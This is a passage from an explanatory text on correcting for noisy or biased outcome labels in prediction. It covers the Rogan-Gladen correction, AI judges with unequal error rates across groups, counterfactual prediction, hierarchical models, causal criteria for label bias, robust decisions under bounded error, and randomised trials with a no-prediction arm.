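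Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, study its use with AI models that grade other models' answers. They prove that prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than the correction when both use the same human labels.

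*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On a test set, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so α was 3.2% and β was 12.9%. If it called 10% of a larger set similar, the corrected figure would be 8.1%. If it called fewer than 3.2% similar, the formula would give a negative share, which the researchers replaced with zero. The estimate of α is based on only three mistakes, so the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 9%. The researchers included this uncertainty in their margins of error.

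Small mistakes matter more as 1 − α − β approaches zero, because the formula divides by it. An error of 0.02 in q becomes an error of about 0.03 in p when 1 − α − β is 0.65, and 0.2 when it is 0.1.

### When error rates differ between groups

The correction can make things worse if one group's labels are less reliable than another's. The school's grader failed 20 of the 60 good short essays, passed 20 of the 40 weak long ones, and made no other mistakes. Over all 200 essays, α is therefore 25% and β is about 17%, but both rates are wrong for the short essays and for the long ones.

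| | Short essays | Long essays |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded pass rate | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Corrected with the overall error rates | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrected with each group's own error rates | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Share that meet the standard | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The overall correction gets the average right, at 0.60, but increases the error in each group from 0.20 to 0.34 because it widens the gap between short and long essays as if that gap were real.

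Fiedler (2026) found the same problem in real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. An AI judge, Mistral Large, graded answers to biology questions from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. According to the answer key, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge's raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a margin of error that excluded the true difference. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, for which 1 − α − β was only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

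Using separate error rates removed most of the bias but left an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful. A prediction-powered estimate had the right direction but put Gemma's lead at 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and making weaker claims when those rates are high or differ a lot between models.

Correcting for a bias that is only suspected is also risky. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tests a method that removes a judge's apparent preference for length. The method helped on a dataset where human labellers didn't favour length. On a set of summaries where people's quality scores rose with length, it reduced the share of the best summaries that the judge identified from 52% to 43%. On another dataset, the share fell from 58% to 52%, but the reference ranking came from GPT-4, which may itself favour long answers.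 As with the school's grader, the judge's decisions alone can't show whether length is a bias or a sign of quality. The penalty on agreement for reward models has a similar weakness, since developers must know which beliefs are false.

### Correcting for label error and past decisions together

Past decisions can change both the outcome and the label's error rates. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, found signs of this when they reanalysed the health-cost case. Among patients outside the care programme, the cost label wrongly flagged 37% of those without high need and missed 39% of those with it. Among enrolled patients, the figures were 64% and 13%. Closer supervision probably led to more spending on enrolled patients, whatever their needs.

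Their method estimates the risk without an intervention, using only past cases that didn't receive it. It makes two changes to the training. The first replaces the usual penalty for a wrong forecast. If L₁ is the penalty a forecast would get if the outcome happened and L₀ the penalty if it didn't, the new penalties are

[(1 − α)L₁ − βL₀] / (1 − α − β) when the label is 1, and

[(1 − β)L₀ − αL₁] / (1 − α − β) when the label is 0.

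Averaged over the label's mistakes, these penalties equal the penalty the forecast would have received for the true outcome. The second change gives more weight to the kinds of case that usually received the intervention, because few of them remain in the data. A case with a 20% chance of not receiving the intervention gets four times the weight of a case with an 80% chance.

If α and β are unknown, developers can estimate them from *anchors*, which are facts about the true outcome. If some patients are known not to have a disease, the share of them diagnosed with it is α. If others are known to have it, for example from a biopsy, the share of them whose diagnosis was missed is β. A reliable estimate of how common the disease is can replace either group.

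Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew every true outcome. The table shows how accurately each model predicted what would happen without the intervention, using 60,000 cases.

| Model | α = 0%, β = 40% | α = 10%, β = 30% | α = 20%, β = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 54% | 53% | 55% |
| True outcomes, but ignoring past decisions | 62% | 61% | 60% |
| Correcting for past decisions only | 51% | 68% | 75% |
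| Correcting for both, with estimated error rates | 69% | 66% | 67% |
| Correcting for both, with known error rates | 74% | 73% | 73% |
| True outcomes without the intervention | 77% | 77% | 77% |

With known error rates, the full method did well in all three columns. With estimated rates, it did much better in the first column than correcting for past decisions alone, but worse in the other two, even though the anchors were exactly right. When α and β are equal, label errors never move a probability across 0.5, so there is little to gain from correcting them.

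The method assumes that error rates are the same for all cases that got the same treatment, which isn't true of the school's essays. It also assumes, like other corrections for past decisions, that the records contain everything that influenced both the decisions and the outcomes. The researchers also tested the method on data from two randomised trials, but they created the label errors by flipping outcomes at fixed rates, so the errors matched the method's assumption about error rates.

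### Modelling how an outcome becomes a record

A *hierarchical model* can allow error rates to differ between people. It has one layer for the unobserved true outcome and another for how that outcome is recorded. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) uses one to predict diabetes from a survey in which people reported whether a doctor had diagnosed them.

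Earlier research estimated that 29% of Americans with diabetes but no health insurance were undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. If two people each have a 10% risk of having diabetes, the chance of a recorded diagnosis is therefore 7.1% for the uninsured person and 8.4% for the insured one. The model assumes that uninsured people need more severe symptoms before they get a diagnosis, and that nobody gets a false one. The researchers couldn't tell from the diagnoses how much more severe, so they chose that number to fit the earlier estimates.

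The survey also included blood tests, which revealed the undiagnosed cases and made it possible to check the predictions. The hierarchical model was well calibrated for actual diabetes. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk, especially for uninsured people when insurance status was an input.

This success depended on good outside information, which came from blood tests. When such information is missing, Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with a range of plausible values. When they did this for the artificial world of arrests and offending, a wrong assumption about how offending varied with policing brought the bias back. Using membership of a protected group in a model may also break anti-discrimination law, even if it makes the predictions more accurate.

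### Deciding whether a label is biased

An organisation may not know any error rates but still understand how the label comes about. Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, give two criteria for such cases:

- If the outcome affects the label, as illness affects spending, the label is unbiased when people with the same outcome have the same distribution of labels in every group.
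- If the label affects the outcome, the label is unbiased when people with the same label have the same distribution of outcomes in every group.

Health spending fails the first test because equally sick Black and White patients don't have equal costs. For a yes-or-no label, passing the test means α and β are the same in every group, as a shared correction requires. But a very inaccurate label can still pass if it is equally inaccurate in every group.

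Developers can use a second, unbiased label to check a model for differences between groups. If the outcome affects this label, and groups with the same score differ on the label, they must also differ on the outcome. Finding no difference on the label doesn't show that the groups have the same outcome, because a noisy label can hide a real difference.

Mhasawade and colleagues applied this to the synthetic version of the health-cost data, treating the number of chronic conditions as the unbiased label. Adding race to a model of spending made costs equal for Black and White patients at the cut-off for referral to a doctor, but the gap in chronic conditions grew. An auditor with only the cost data might have called the change a success.

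The criteria need at least one label that developers already believe is unbiased, and developers can't identify that label from the data. Chronic conditions may not qualify, since people who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses.

### Acting when only bounds are known

Even without knowing the exact error rates, a user may be able to work out how wrong a forecast could be. If at most 15% of the labels are wrong at every level of the forecast, the true probability is within 0.15 of the forecast. A cautious user with a threshold of 0.5 could then act only on forecasts of at least 0.65, where acting is worthwhile even in the worst case.

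Another user might want to minimise the largest possible regret, which is the gap between what they get and what the better action would have given them. If the label could overstate or understate the risk by the same amount, that user would keep the threshold at 0.5, because failing to act could lose as much as acting wrongly. If the label could only overstate the risk, by up to 0.15, the threshold would rise to 0.575. So the right threshold depends on the user's aim as well as the bounds on the error.

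*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2026) develops a general version of the first approach. The user considers every set of true probabilities that fits what they know about the forecast's calibration, and picks the policy with the best worst-case result. This means trusting the forecast if it is fully calibrated, and ignoring it and taking the safest action if there is no calibration guarantee. In tests on two datasets, the cautious policy did better than trusting the forecasts when conditions deteriorated, and only slightly worse when they didn't.

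These guarantees must concern the outcome, so testing against the label cannot provide them. Wide bounds also make the forecasts less useful. In the two-group example the errors are 0.3, so the cautious user would need a forecast of at least 0.8 to act, and would never get one. That avoids the loss of 100 from following the forecasts, but gives up the gain of 50 available to someone who understood them.

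### Changing what people see

Developers can train several models on different labels and show all the results. A patient who ranks high for chronic conditions but not for cost is a good candidate for a doctor's review. If the models rank patients similarly, the choice of label matters less, but the labels may still share a flaw.

It may also help to describe the output accurately. The school could present its model's 80% as the share of similar essays the old grader passed, rather than as an essay's chance of meeting the standard. An AI forecast could come with a note that it largely follows a market price. Readers would then have reason to ask how the judgement relates to the outcome, and whether they had already counted the same evidence. This takes almost no effort, but it may not be enough, because a busy clinician may read any percentage as the patient's risk.

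Withholding the output is the surest way to prevent misuse. An organisation can do this selectively, for example by showing forecasts only for the types of case where an audit has confirmed them. Little is lost if people make good decisions without the forecast, but withholding even a flawed one could make things worse if their own judgement is poor. The organisation therefore needs evidence about both the forecast and people's unaided decisions.

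Coston and colleagues object that many checklists for responsible AI assume that the organisation will release the model once it has completed every step. They suggest first asking whether a model is appropriate for the task at all, and in particular whether the available data contain a measure of what the decision-maker wants to know. An organisation that asks this before building anything can still decide against the model without wasting much work or money.

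### A trial with a no-prediction arm

All these methods leave some doubt about whether people would be better off without the prediction. A randomised trial can test this directly. Researchers would randomly assign doctors either to work as usual or to see the model's output, then measure the outcome of interest in the same way for both groups. The difference between the groups would include all the effects of having the prediction, such as overlap with what doctors already know, misplaced trust and sensible overrides, so researchers would not need to know α or β. A third group, using a model trained on a better label, would show whether the flawed model is also worse than that model.

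Assigning doctors rather than individual patients to each group keeps habits learned with the model out of the comparison group. The trial should last long enough for those habits to form. In the earlier example of a biased model, doctors' accuracy fell from 75% to 72% at first. With the same chances of a false alarm and a missed effect as before, detecting that fall would take about 3,400 decisions in each group. Once the harm had grown to 10 percentage points, about 330 would be enough. These numbers rise because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar. With 50 decisions per doctor and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the trial would need about 3.5 times as many decisions.

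A trial also avoids one problem with past decisions, because researchers don't need to know how each treated patient would have fared without treatment. If more patients survive in one group than in the other, and chance can't explain the gap, the first group's way of making decisions is better for survival.

Evaluation is harder when researchers can't observe the outcome in either group. Measuring success by the flawed label would repeat the original mistake, and using the model may also change how accurately the label records the outcome. Suppose 2% of patients have a stroke whether or not doctors see a risk score, but the score leads doctors to order more tests, and they detect 75% of strokes instead of 60%. Recorded strokes would rise from 1.2% to 1.5% of patients, which would make a useful model look harmful.

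If a better measure exists but is expensive, researchers can use it on a random sample from each group and combine the results with the cheaper records. They should estimate the records' errors separately for each group, since a shared correction would not account for the change in testing.

If the outcome takes years to appear, researchers can use an earlier sign of it, called a *surrogate*. Mhasawade and colleagues explain that this works only if the intervention affects the final outcome entirely through the surrogate, and no unmeasured factor affects both the surrogate and the final outcome. Combining several surrogates makes the first condition easier to meet. But researchers also need other data that include the final outcome, to learn how the surrogates relate to it.

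For offending, such data don't exist. Surveys that ask people about their own offending would help, though some people will lie. Researchers could then report under which assumptions about unrecorded crime a risk score would do better than unaided judges, and under which it would do worse. The court would have to decide which assumptions it believed.
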